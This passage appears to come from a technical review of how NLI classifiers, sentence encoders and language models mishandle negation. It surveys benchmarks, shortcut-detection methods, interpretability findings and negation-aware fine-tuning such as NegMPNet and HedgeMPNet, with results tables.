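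Two earlier results suggest that the broader rule, which treats any negation cue in the premise as a sign of contradiction, isn't dominant in practice. The NLI cross-encoder in the hate speech test correctly labelled every hateful text that negates a positive statement, and when NLI models made errors on NevIR, they mostly ranked the passage with the negation higher. A model following the rule would have done the opposite in both cases.

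### NLI tests built around negation

In 2020, Hossain and colleagues built a test in which negation matters more. They took 500 pairs each from SNLI, MNLI and RTE (a group of older, smaller datasets) and added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. They labelled the resulting 4,500 pairs by hand because negating one sentence often doesn't produce a contradiction. "Two people are working on computers" entails "Two people are near the computers", but "Two people are not working on computers" leaves open whether anyone is near them.

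They fine-tuned RoBERTa on each original dataset and then tested it on the new pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test pairs | RTE | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 75.8 | 91.6 | 87.9 |
| Original pairs that contain a negation | 78.1 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| New pairs | 62.5 | 51.9 | 66.7 |
| New pairs, always giving the most common label | 78.9 | 56.5 | 39.3 |
| New pairs with "not" only in the premise | 70.8 | 46.4 | 66.2 |

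The last row is closest to zero-shot classification, where a text with a negation is compared with a label sentence without one. On the SNLI version, 62.0% of these pairs are neutral and 32.0% are contradictions, so a model that overused "contradiction" would do badly. RoBERTa's 46.4% accuracy is consistent with this, but the study does not report errors by label. Adding 70% of the new pairs to the training data raised accuracy on the other 30% from 52.0% to 75.3% for SNLI, but only from 64.0% to 67.3% for MNLI.

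Hossain and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment that gives more direct evidence. Adding negation cues to the beginning or end of SNLI hypotheses cut accuracy to almost zero on pairs whose correct label was entailment or neutral. Because the added words were unrelated to the sentences, the experiment isolates the shortcut almost completely, though it uses texts that no one would write.

A later test, NaN-NLI, examines negation cues with a narrow scope. Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022), in *Not another Negation Benchmark*, took sentences such as "They saw not one but three dolphins" from a grammar of English and wrote about five hypotheses for each, changing as few words as possible. This produced 258 pairs. RoBERTa trained on MNLI had an F1 of 0.580 on them, compared with 0.676 on the MNLI part of the 2020 test and 0.862 on ordinary MNLI pairs with negation. The model labelled every hypothesis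 correctly for only 12 of the 48 premises.

Most of RoBERTa's errors on NaN-NLI were wrong predictions of entailment, whereas the negation shortcut leads to wrong predictions of contradiction. Truong and colleagues attribute these errors to another bias in MNLI, where sentence pairs that share many words are usually labelled as entailment. On the other two test sets, the model did best on contradictions, which they attribute to the negation shortcut. The same model can therefore make either error, depending on how many words the sentences share. A review and a label sentence share few words, so the bias towards entailment should matter less in zero-shot classification.

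Error rates varied widely with the type of negation. The best model, which had also trained on the MNLI part of the 2020 test, failed on 56% of pairs in which "not" modifies a quantity, as in "not many", and on 42% of those with a double negative, such as "not unattractive". It made no errors on sentences of the form "not on Friday but on Saturday". Reviewers often use understatement like "not unattractive", so the errors on double negatives would carry over to sentiment classification.

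Small models still score low on some negation tests. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports 6.0 for both BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on NMoNLI, and 62.8 and 64.4 on ScoNe-NLI. *ScoNe* (2023) describes NMoNLI as a set of altered SNLI sentences in which a negation reverses the usual direction of entailment. For example, owning a dog entails owning an animal, but not owning an animal entails not owning a dog. A model that ignored both negations and applied the affirmative rule would score far below chance, as these models did. This is negation insensitivity, not the shortcut. Further training on text with negation cues improved most of the models. The scores describe small classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, which are old networks, and not current language models.

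### Finding and removing shortcuts: UNMASK

A bias in the training data does not prove that a trained model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe an automatic procedure that tests for this in several steps:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of Python that returns true or false for any example.
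2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with one label more often than chance would allow, and that do so again on held-out data. For MNLI, this and the removal of duplicates cut 625 candidates to 10.
3. GPT-4o edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the right answer, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the answer independently.
4. The classifier labels the original and edited versions. If the probability of the associated label falls by more than three points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the classifier counts as relying on the pattern.

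The next table shows four of the patterns that are associated with contradiction in MNLI. The odds ratio is the odds of a contradiction when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Odds ratio | Share of contradictions with the pattern | Change in probability of contradiction after removal | Models that rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis contains a negation word | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
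| Only one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" | 5.58 | 6.4% | −8.6 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Premise contains "there", "is", "are" or "was", and hypothesis contains "no" or "none" | 5.39 | 4.2% | −6.8 points | BERT |
| Premise contains "always", "all" or "every", and hypothesis contains "never", "none" or "no" | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 points | Neither |

"There is nothing I don't love here" paired with "This text is positive" fits the second pattern, since only the review contains "nothing". Both models rely on this pattern, so the broader rule has some influence. But an average change of eight or nine points would flip only borderline cases, whereas the extreme classifier treats every cue as decisive. The changes may also overstate the effect of negation, because the edits often removed several patterns at once.

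Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a model need not learn a strong bias in its data as a shortcut. That may be true in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. Its average change was about as large as for the other patterns, and the test had only 27 edited pairs.

They then used several methods to reduce the models' reliance on these patterns, and tested the resulting models as zero-shot sentiment classifiers on SST-2. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

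| Method | How it works | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| JTT | Trains again with more weight on examples the first model got wrong | 83.2 | 84.2 |
| PoE | Trains alongside a simple model that sees only the shortcut patterns | 82.0 | 79.7 |
| DFR | Retrains only the classification head on balanced groups of examples | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| LEACE | Erases the directions in the embedding that encode the patterns | 80.4 | 77.6 |

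Across all the methods tested, 11 of the 15 results were lower than the baseline, mostly by less than two points. Differences this small are hard to separate from the variation between runs. JTT, which doesn't target named patterns, was the only method that helped both models. It was also erratic, raising RoBERTa's zero-shot accuracy on news topics by 9 points and lowering BERT's by 13.

Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the shortcuts are partly useful outside NLI, so removing them hurts performance. A simpler reason to expect little change is that some of the shortcuts rely on shared words or the length of the hypothesis, which give a classifier little information when every label sentence is short and nearly identical. The scores combine sentences with and without a negation, so a gain on "not bad" could have offset a loss on "not good" in the total.

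### Whether few-shot heads learn the same shortcut

A head trained on a few labelled reviews uses no NLI data, but those reviews can be biased in the same way. If "not" appears in four of the eight negative reviews and in none of the positive ones, a negative weight on negation lowers the training error. The head will then tend to give lower scores to "not bad" and "does not overheat".

Such an imbalance can arise by chance. Suppose that 30% of reviews contain a negation, as in the SST-2 validation sentences, and that negation is equally common in both classes. With eight examples per class, the number of reviews containing a negation will differ by three or more between the classes in about 17% of random draws. In half of those draws, negation will be more common in the positive class, so the head would learn to associate "not" with positive reviews. With 64 examples per class, a proportionally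 equal imbalance almost never occurs by chance.

SetFit could build the shortcut into the encoder as well. In the case above, 48 possible pairs join a review that contains a negation with one that doesn't, and SetFit would push 32 of them apart. It would pull together all six pairs in which both reviews contain a negation. The encoder could therefore reduce its training loss by grouping texts by whether they contain "not", although it could also do so by using words like "terrible".

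The nearest experimental evidence comes from larger training sets. Ravuru and Srivastava ran their procedure on BERT models fine-tuned for sentiment. One pattern it found in SST-2 was a group of phrases, including "not enough" and "not as", that appeared only in negative reviews in the held-out data. But only five of the ten SST-2 patterns had enough examples for the editing test, and the model relied on none of those five. This result is reassuring for a classifier with plenty of training data, but it comes from a single training run, and the experiment did not directly test "not" on its own.

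Ravuru and Srivastava's results for DFR are closer to the few-shot case, because DFR trains a new head on a frozen encoder. The training examples are balanced so that a pattern such as negation is equally common under every label. On MNLI, BERT's accuracy on neutral pairs that contain a negation fell from 62.1% to 37.9%, and RoBERTa's barely changed. Balancing should have helped most with these pairs, because relying on the negation gives the wrong answer. In a toxicity task with two labels, DFR raised BERT's accuracy on its worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the difference to the encoder, which already separated toxic from harmless comments well but did not separate the NLI labels in a way that a new head could use.

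Balanced examples are therefore worth including but may not be enough. Sentiment classification, like the toxicity task, has two labels that a good encoder already separates. However, balance cannot help a linear head if the encoder adds the same δ to the embedding for every "not".

### Why average accuracy hides both errors

A classifier that treats "not" as a sign of a negative review gives the right label when "not" reverses something favourable, as in "not good", which is the word's most familiar use in reviews. It can therefore score almost the same as a classifier that ignores negation, although the two fail on different reviews.

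In the SST-2 validation data, negation decides the label in 37% of the sentences that contain it. Suppose the negation reverses favourable wording in nine in ten of that 37%, and the remaining 63% are split evenly between positive and negative reviews. The table shows how the two extreme classifiers would do if they made no other errors.

| Review with a negation | Share | Ignores the cue | Treats any cue as negative |
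|---|---|---|---|
| I am not happy with this phone | 33.3% | wrong | right |
| This phone is not bad | 3.7% | wrong | wrong |
| This phone is great and does not overheat | 31.5% | right | wrong |
| This phone is terrible and has no charger | 31.5% | right | right |
| **Accuracy on reviews with a negation** | | **63.0%** | **64.8%** |

If 30% of all reviews contain a negation, the two classifiers' overall accuracies are 88.9% and 89.4%. These figures don't show which type of error each classifier makes, and a separate score for reviews with a negation doesn't distinguish the classifiers either.

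In the 2020 results of Hossain and colleagues, for example, RoBERTa did as well on the original SNLI pairs with a negation as on all the original pairs, but it got only about half of the new pairs right. A separate score for the original pairs with a negation would not have revealed the problem. Those pairs were written in the same way as the training data, so a shortcut learned from the training data also works on them.

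## Evidence from language models more widely

Developers usually build a sentence encoder from a backbone, a language model already trained to predict words in a large body of text, and train it further on pairs of sentences. Sentence-BERT came from BERT, and many newer encoders come from generative models such as Qwen and Mistral. An encoder's trouble with negation could therefore come from the backbone, or it could arise later, when contrastive training rewards matching subject matter or when pooling merges the token vectors into one.

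### Early results

BERT learned by filling in blanked-out words, so researchers tested it in the same way. Ettinger (2019, *What BERT is not*) compared the probabilities that BERT gave to a true and a false ending of simple sentences. The true ending always had the higher probability in sentences like "A robin is a ...", but never in negated sentences like "A robin is not a ...". For the negated robin sentence, the larger BERT's top two guesses were "robin" and "bird". Kassner and Schütze (2019, *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*) inserted negations into more than 40,000 factual prompts. BERT's first guess for both "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ..." was "fly", with slightly more probability in the negated version.

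Later tests, such as the 2022 reading test CondaQA, used whole questions. Each group of questions in CondaQA covers a passage containing a negation and versions of that passage that reword the negation, change its scope or remove it. RoBERTa-large answered 54.1% of the questions correctly, but it got every question right in only 13.6% of the groups.

For a while, larger models did worse on negation, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) summarises a 2023 study of GPT-3 and similar models. In that study, larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, or were less sensitive, and only instruction tuning (further training on following instructions) reduced the problem. A likely reason is that larger models have learned more facts. A model that gives "fly" a higher probability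 after "Birds can" will also give it a higher probability after "Birds cannot".

In at least some model families, larger models now handle negation better than smaller ones. NeQA is a set of negated questions with two possible answers each. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Llama 3.2 scored 38% on NeQA with 1 billion parameters and 63% with 3 billion, while an older model with 6 billion had scored 44%. Guessing would score about 50%, so 38% suggests that the smallest model often answered as if the negation weren't there.

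### Rare negations or the wrong training task

Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in language models' training text, but their own experiment suggests that rarity is not the whole cause. They trained BERT from scratch on an artificial language with as many negated sentences as affirmative ones. The language had 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives, so if "x is good" was true, "x is not bad" was also true. For 30% of the subjects, they left out either the affirmative or the negated sentences, and BERT had to infer the missing ones.

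BERT filled in the blank correctly for 90% of the sentences it had seen and 20% of those it hadn't. Kassner and Schütze then trained it on labelled examples to judge whether a sentence was true, and it judged every unseen sentence correctly. Choosing among 20 adjectives is harder than a true-or-false judgement, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Still, the network could learn the rule, but it did not do so by predicting words, even when half of the sentences contained "not".

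Ettinger found signs that BERT had learned common phrasings instead of a rule for negation. The larger BERT gave the true ending the higher probability for every negated item when the sentences were more natural, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ...", but for none when they were less natural. Ettinger attributes the difference to how often such statements occur in the training text, although this part of the test had only 16 sentences. The fine-tuned sentiment models in the template tests showed a similar pattern. DistilBERT handled "This book is not awful" but failed on rarer phrasings. An encoder built on such a model might also handle "not good" and fail on "I can't find anything bad to say".

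### Repeated answers in recent models

A team at Seoul National University tested more recent models in October 2026. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", which any city except Madrid would answer correctly. The table shows the result mentioned earlier from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* for each model. It is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model gave the same answer to the negated version.

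| Model | Same answer repeated under negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 37.4% |

The three Gemma models improved with size, so they showed no inverse scaling. But each model repeated its original answer more often when it was more confident of that answer, which fits the explanation of inverse scaling above. When a model changed its answer, the new answer was almost always of the right kind, such as another city.

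These figures probably overstate how often the models misread "not" in ordinary use. People seldom ask questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a model may treat the "not" as a mistake. The team used GPT-5.6 Luna to check the questions and removed 17% of them, mostly because "never" added a meaning about time. Luna also graded the answers, including its own. Its grades for one Gemma model's answers matched human annotators' grades 96% of the time. Neither Luna nor Claude Sonnet 5 is its developer's strongest model, so the results do not show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

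### Why the original answer wins

Two studies have looked inside the models for the cause, and in both the models register the negation. In the study by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, "not" nearly always moved the models' scores in the right direction, but often not far enough. In Llama 3.1-8B, attention copies information about "not" to the position of the negated word within the first few layers. By the fourth layer, a simple classifier could use the vector at that position to determine almost perfectly whether the word was negated. Layers around the fourteenth then build a representation of the whole phrase and pass it to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

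Attention in later layers works against this by raising the score of words that usually go with the negated one, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". When Zhou and colleagues blocked the late attention layers at the end of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 45–58% to 64–69%. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they are for the layer that worked best for each model. The shortcut appears to come from pretraining. Across OLMo 2's training checkpoints, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first and then partly recovered.

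The Seoul team studied Gemma 3-12B in most detail. In its middle layers, "not" changed the vector at the end of the prompt in much the same way whatever the question was. The individual changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with their mean. Subtracting that mean change brought back the original answer in up to 49% of cases. In the later layers, three further changes produce the new answer:

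- Some attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, take less from the words that identify the original answer, such as "Spain".
- Other heads take more from the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of".
- Certain neurons raise the scores of particular alternatives, such as "Paris". The top 1% of the neurons in these layers account for about 40% of the estimated effect.

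The neurons tend to promote the same few alternatives regardless of which answer the question excludes. The method fails when the promoted alternative is the excluded answer, as "Paris" would be for "What is not the capital of France?" This resembles the negation shortcut in classifiers.

When the model failed, the same changes occurred but were weaker. For example, one head's attention to the words that identify the answer fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. Doubling the changes in 256 selected neurons corrected about 41% of the failures. The evidence is strongest for the Gemma models, because subtracting the mean change had much less effect in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

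Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to a competing shortcut, while the Seoul team attributes them to a correction that is too weak. The two studies used different prompts, and both explanations may hold. Under either explanation, the backbone has information about the negation that its output does not fully use.

### Negation in controlled inference tasks

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (November 2026) examines how models combine two negations in NLI. Let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, and let m be 1 if the assumption and the claim describe the same event and 0 if they don't. The proposed rule is

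r = m · p(assumption) · p(claim)

where r = 1 means that the claim is true, r = −1 that it is false and r = 0 that the assumption does not settle it. "John did not visit PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false, because r = 1 · (−1) · 1 = −1. It makes "John did not visit PlaceA" true, because the two minus signs cancel. It leaves "John visited PlaceB" open.

The study gave seven open models 42,000 short prompts of this kind and compared their scores for the answers T, F and U (true, false and undetermined). The table gives accuracy in percent.

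| Model | Same event | Different event | Three assumptions, one relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7 | 94.8 | 98.1 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3 | 98.9 | 89.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1 | 57.4 | 91.6 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9 | 51.7 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1 | 0.1 | 50.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B failed the task completely, and OLMo 3 7B and Granite 4.1 8B solved only parts of it. But Llama and Gemma answered "true" to nearly every prompt, including those without a negation, so they may have had trouble with the answer format or with zero-shot prompts in general. Their scores are therefore weak evidence about negation.

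To test whether the models use the proposed rule, the study replaced part of the internal vector for one prompt with the corresponding part from another. In Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, it found a part that seems to encode whether the two sentences agree in polarity. Swapping in the opposite value reversed the answer more than 99% of the time when both prompts described matching events. The effect carried over from "did not" to "never" and "failed to". But swapping in the same value from a prompt with different events usually changed an answer that should have stayed the same. The part may therefore encode the decision "true" or "false" rather than polarity agreement in general.

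A good model with 8 billion parameters can now reliably make simple inferences with one or two negations. Qwen3-8B was right 99.8% of the time with each of six forms of negation, including "failed to" and "it is not the case that". Models can also solve some older NLI tests after training on them. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large had been trained on SNLI when they got the very low NMoNLI scores mentioned earlier, but training such encoders on NMoNLI's own training set raises accuracy above 99%. Here too, the backbone could learn the rule once the labelled examples required it.

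Natural sentences remain harder for small models. The study also used 155 sets of four MNLI pairs, in which "not" appears in neither sentence, one or both. Qwen3-8B labelled 80.2% of the pairs correctly and got all four right in 54.8% of the sets. Phi-4 Mini got 54.8% of the pairs and 18.1% of the sets right.

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

The way a question expresses its negation can change the answers of much larger models. Hasan and colleagues gave 29 models 14,320 prompts about probability. One asks whether Savir "might" be at a party, given that he will "probably" be there. They turned off step-by-step reasoning where the model allowed it, and wrote some of the negated questions in two ways:

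| Model | "Is it incorrect ...?" or "Is it invalid ...?" | "Is it not correct ...?" or "Is it not valid ...?" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% |
| All 29 models | 52.3% | 33.6% |

Scores of about 20% on yes-or-no questions are too low to come from guessing, so the models were following some other rule. Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that ...?" can be a request for agreement. Someone who answers "yes" to "Is it not correct that Savir might come?" usually means that Savir might come, but the benchmark counts "no" as the right answer. A model that ignored the "not" would also answer "yes", so the test cannot distinguish ignoring "not" from reading the question normally. The low scores are therefore poor evidence that Claude Opus 4.7 mishandles "not".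 Reviews contain the same construction, as in "Isn't this a great phone?", which is still praise.

The study also found strong biases towards one answer. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" to nearly every question and got 54.8% right overall. Hasan and colleagues therefore scored each model separately on questions with the correct answer "yes" and those with the correct answer "no", and used the lower score. Only nine of the 29 models exceeded 50% on this measure, and the best reached 67.5%.

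This matters for rerankers that score a label by the probability of "yes" relative to "no". A preference for either answer that adds the same amount to every label's log-odds does not affect how the labels rank. But it can cause errors in a system that judges each label against a fixed threshold, like the negation shortcut in the earlier NLI example.

### Training a backbone on negation cues

If sentence encoders inherit the weakness from the language models they are built on, improving those models should improve the encoders. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (September 2026) tests this by giving existing models extra training on consecutive Wikipedia sentences. The model reads one sentence and predicts whether the next contains a negation cue. The data has about 1.8 million examples and 214 cues, divided equally among affixes such as "un-" in "uncomfortable", single words such as "not"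 and phrases such as "no longer".

The table gives accuracy on CondaQA in percent. BERT and RoBERTa were also trained on CondaQA's training questions, while the Llama models answered without examples.

| Extra training | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 54.1 | 48.6 | 58.9 |
| Ordinary next-sentence prediction | 46.0 | 63.9 | 32.3 | 51.8 |
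| Single-word cues | 48.3 | 65.2 | 48.8 | 59.1 |
| Phrases | 48.9 | 65.4 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Affixes | 50.1 | 68.0 | 50.1 | 59.6 |

Affixes gave the best result for all four models. The study suggests that models already handle common words like "not" fairly well and that affixes provide more varied examples, since the data has 167 affixal cues and only 36 single-word cues. But affixes still gave the best result when the researchers used six cues of each type with equal numbers of examples, so variety cannot be the only reason. In that test, the lead over phrases was as small as 0.1 points, in Llama 3.2 3B.

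Most of RoBERTa's large gain came from ordinary continued training, which raised accuracy by 9.8 points without targeting negation. Training on affixes added only another 4.1 points. This conflicts with the study's conclusion that ordinary continued training harms performance. Results on the other benchmarks were also mixed. On ScoNe-NLI, for example, training on affixes lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 64.4% to 61.7%.

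The NevIR results bear most directly on whether a search model inherits its backbone's grasp of negation. The researchers used the Sentence Transformers library to fine-tune BERT and RoBERTa, with and without the extra training, on NevIR's training data. With affixes, the extra training raised accuracy on single questions from 69.7% to 72.0% for BERT and from 73.8% to 77.4% for RoBERTa. A search model therefore gains some, but not much, of the benefit when its backbone has learned more about negation.

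### From a language model to a pooled vector

An encoder built from a language model keeps the model's network but not its next-word predictions, and contrastive training changes the network's weights. The encoder may therefore not share the language model's strengths and weaknesses. Some embedding models built on large generative models do well on negation, but others do no better than ordinary encoders on SemAntoNeg.

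A backbone language model can also handle a negated question better than the encoder built from it. On NevIR, Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters read the question and both passages together and got about twice as many pairs right as a bi-encoder built on a model of the same family and size.

The rule from the NLI study shows what an encoder's vector would need to do as well. Let z be a vector of length 1 that stands for an event, with different events at right angles, so that the dot product of two such vectors equals m. If an encoder gave each sentence the vector p · z, the dot product of an assumption and a claim would be

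(p₁z₁) · (p₂z₂) = p₁p₂ (z₁ · z₂) = r

which is exactly the rule. A bi-encoder could therefore compute it in principle. But this encoder would place every sentence opposite its negation, the arrangement that Kang and colleagues derived for CLIP-type spaces, and training on search data teaches encoders the reverse. A sentiment classifier, as explained earlier, needs much less.

The layer that supplies the vector may matter too. In the middle layers of Gemma 3-12B, "not" makes nearly the same change for every question. With such a constant δ, a linear classifier on those vectors could not label both "not happy" and "not bad" correctly. In later layers the change depends more on the question, but in the models that Zhou and colleagues studied, those layers also contain the shortcut. Encoders built on generative models often use the last token's vector from the final layer, which could contain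 both the useful changes and the shortcut. Neither study tested encoders, and contrastive training may change what these layers compute.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* found that training on the same artificial examples of negation improved both a text encoder and a language model, but made the language model slightly worse at mathematics. This suggests that the two models share a gap in their training data, but not that the encoder's problem comes from the backbone.

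A more direct test would apply one contrastive training recipe to several backbones, such as Qwen3-8B, which passes the controlled inference task, and Llama 3.1 8B, which fails it. Each encoder and each original model would then classify the same negated reviews. If the encoder built on Qwen3-8B did clearly better, the weakness with negation would be partly inherited from the backbone. If both encoders failed on reviews that the original Qwen3-8B labelled correctly, contrastive training or pooling would be the more likely cause.

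## Attempts to fix the problem, and what they reveal about its cause

Each attempt to fix how encoders handle negation also tests why they handle it badly. Contrastive training rarely puts a sentence and its negation in the same batch. If this is the main cause, adding such pairs should help quickly. If one vector has trouble representing both the subject and the negation, the gains from adding pairs should level off, or the encoder should get worse at something else.

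### Training on sentences and their negations

Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023) made an early attempt in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*. They compiled CANNOT, a dataset of 68,780 sentence pairs. Half pair a sentence with its negation or another contradiction, and half pair it with a paraphrase. Most of the contradictions are altered versions of claims from Wikipedia. Others were made by a rule-based program that negated 2,110 sentences from online reviews. They then trained all-mpnet-base-v2, one of the "all" encoders, for a single pass over the data to produce NegMPNet.

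The embedding benchmark MTEB measures how this affected classification by training a classification head on frozen embeddings. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is for *all-mpnet-base-v2-negation*, a second encoder that the same project trained on CANNOT from the same starting point.

| Dataset | Before | NegMPNet | Second encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 67.1 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
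| Amazon reviews, star rating | 31.9 | 41.9 | 37.8 |
| Emotions in tweets | 39.7 | 46.0 | 45.6 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 55.5 | 59.0 | 58.4 |
| IMDb film reviews | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.7 |
| Banking questions | 81.9 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

The gain of 19 points on Amazon reviews is too large for negation alone to explain. If negation decides the label as often as in SST-2, a classifier that is otherwise right 86% of the time would lose only about eight points by ignoring every negation. Training on opposites probably also made the vectors reflect sentiment more strongly in reviews without a "not". Results also vary considerably between training runs. On IMDb, one encoder ended up below the starting point and the other above it.

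NegMPNet's average score on MTEB's retrieval tasks fell from 43.1 to 36.1. Two of the three largest drops were on SciFact (65.6 to 30.8), which asks for research that supports or refutes a claim, and ArguAna (46.5 to 19.5), which asks for counterarguments. In both tasks the right result often contradicts the query, so an encoder that places opposites far apart will tend to miss it.

### More varied negations: HedgeMPNet

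*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* suggests that CANNOT's negations were too uniform. For the paper's own dataset, GPT-3.5 wrote four negated versions of each of 31,000 sentences: one with a negated verb, one with a word such as "no" or "never", one with an affix and one with an antonym. It also wrote two hedged versions, which express uncertainty, such as "I will probably go to school" for "I will go to school". Combining each sentence with one hedged and one negated version gives eight triples per sentence, or 248,000 in all.

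They trained all-mpnet-base-v2 with the hedged version h as the match for the sentence q and the negated versions n as explicit non-matches:

loss = −log [ e^s(q, h) / (e^s(q, h) + Σ e^s(q, n)) ]

where s is the cosine similarity. A small example shows why the choice of non-matches matters. Suppose that training multiplies similarities by 20, and that the match has a similarity of 0.90. If the only non-match is an unrelated sentence with a similarity of 0.10, the loss is log(1 + e^−16), which is practically zero, so the encoder learns nothing from it. If the non-match is a negation with a similarity of 0.95, the loss is log(1 + e) ≈ 1.31, and the encoder can reduce it only by separating the two sentences.

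The new encoder, HedgeMPNet, got 40.6% of NevIR pairs right, compared with 8.1% before training and 18.1% for NegMPNet. On ExcluIR, a test of queries that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?", it scored 73.1%, up from 69.3%. NegMPNet scored 46.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that variety in the training data matters more than quantity. Performance on negation began to improve with as few as 10,000 triples, and they found that about 150,000 gave the best balance between negation and general performance.

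One example suggests that HedgeMPNet does more than react to negation cues. The similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. The similarity between "Global warming is real" and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" rose from 0.78 to 0.85, despite the "no". The hedges may have helped, because most of the longer hedging phrases in the prompts contain a negation, as in "not entirely sure". Cues therefore appeared in matches as well as in non-matches.

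The training data still lacks pairs that match "not bad" with "good", which a sentiment classifier needs. The encoder therefore learns what a negated sentence should be far from, but not what it should be near. It could reduce much of this loss by adding a similar δ to the embedding of every negated sentence, which would leave "not bad" on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary.

HedgeMPNet's average on MTEB's classification tasks rose from 65.1 to 69.7. The researchers report a large increase on the sentiment datasets and attribute it to the hedging and negation that people use to express opinions. As with NegMPNet, part of the increase may come from better handling of sentiment in general.

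They also trained encoders on only one half of the data. When they left out the generated negations, they used the source dataset's own non-matches instead, and when they left out the hedges, they used its own matches. The table gives scores in percent, and its MTEB rows cover fewer tasks than the averages above.

| Test | Before | Negations only | Hedges only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 8.1 | 35.7 | 9.8 | 40.6 |
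| ExcluIR | 69.3 | 76.1 | 64.8 | 73.1 |
| MTEB classification | 64.6 | 65.2 | 63.9 | 66.3 |
| MTEB retrieval | 48.5 | 30.9 | 48.8 | 34.6 |

Training on hedges left retrieval scores unchanged, while training on negations lowered them by 18 points. The loss therefore comes from learning negation rather than from further training in general. Someone who uses the encoder only to classify reviews can ignore this loss, but it matters if the same vectors are used for search.

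### Training on NevIR itself

Weller and colleagues tried the most direct fix for search models, training them on 948 pairs from NevIR for 20 epochs, or passes over the data. The bi-encoder multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1 made most of its gains in fewer than three epochs and levelled off at about 50%, up from 11.1%. The late-interaction model ColBERT took nearly all 20 epochs to reach a similar level.

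Fifty percent is far below the 100% that three human annotators achieved, although the later review by Bian and colleagues suggests that some NevIR questions have no clear answer. MonoT5-base, a cross-encoder, reached more than 70% after training on the same pairs.

The bi-encoder became much worse at ordinary search. The usual measure on MS MARCO is mean reciprocal rank, in which a query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second and so on, and 0 if it is outside the top ten. Petcu and colleagues tracked this score and accuracy on NevIR while training the same bi-encoder on NevIR, on about 2,100 examples generated from their taxonomy, or on a mixture of the two. Each cell gives the share of NevIR pairs right, followed by the MS MARCO score.

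| Training data | After 1 epoch | After 6 epochs | After 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 12%, 0.35 | 51%, 0.17 | 52%, 0.06 |
| Generated examples | 34%, 0.33 | 38%, 0.07 | 40%, 0.03 |
| Mixture | 36%, 0.26 | 52%, 0.03 | 50%, 0.01 |

One epoch of training on the generated examples gave most of the benefit and reduced search performance only slightly. Nineteen more epochs added six points on NevIR but left the encoder almost unable to search. Stopping early therefore preserves most of the gain on negation without much harm to search. Van den Elsen and colleagues chose the epoch with the best average of the NevIR and MS MARCO scores instead of the one with the best NevIR score. The bi-encoder then scored 48.9% on NevIR instead of 50.1%, but 0.20 on MS MARCO instead of 0.06.

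After training on NevIR, the bi-encoder no longer matched exact terms reliably, and for a query about one well-known person it ranked passages about other people higher. NevIR's passages come in pairs on the same subject, so training on them does not teach an encoder to keep different subjects apart.

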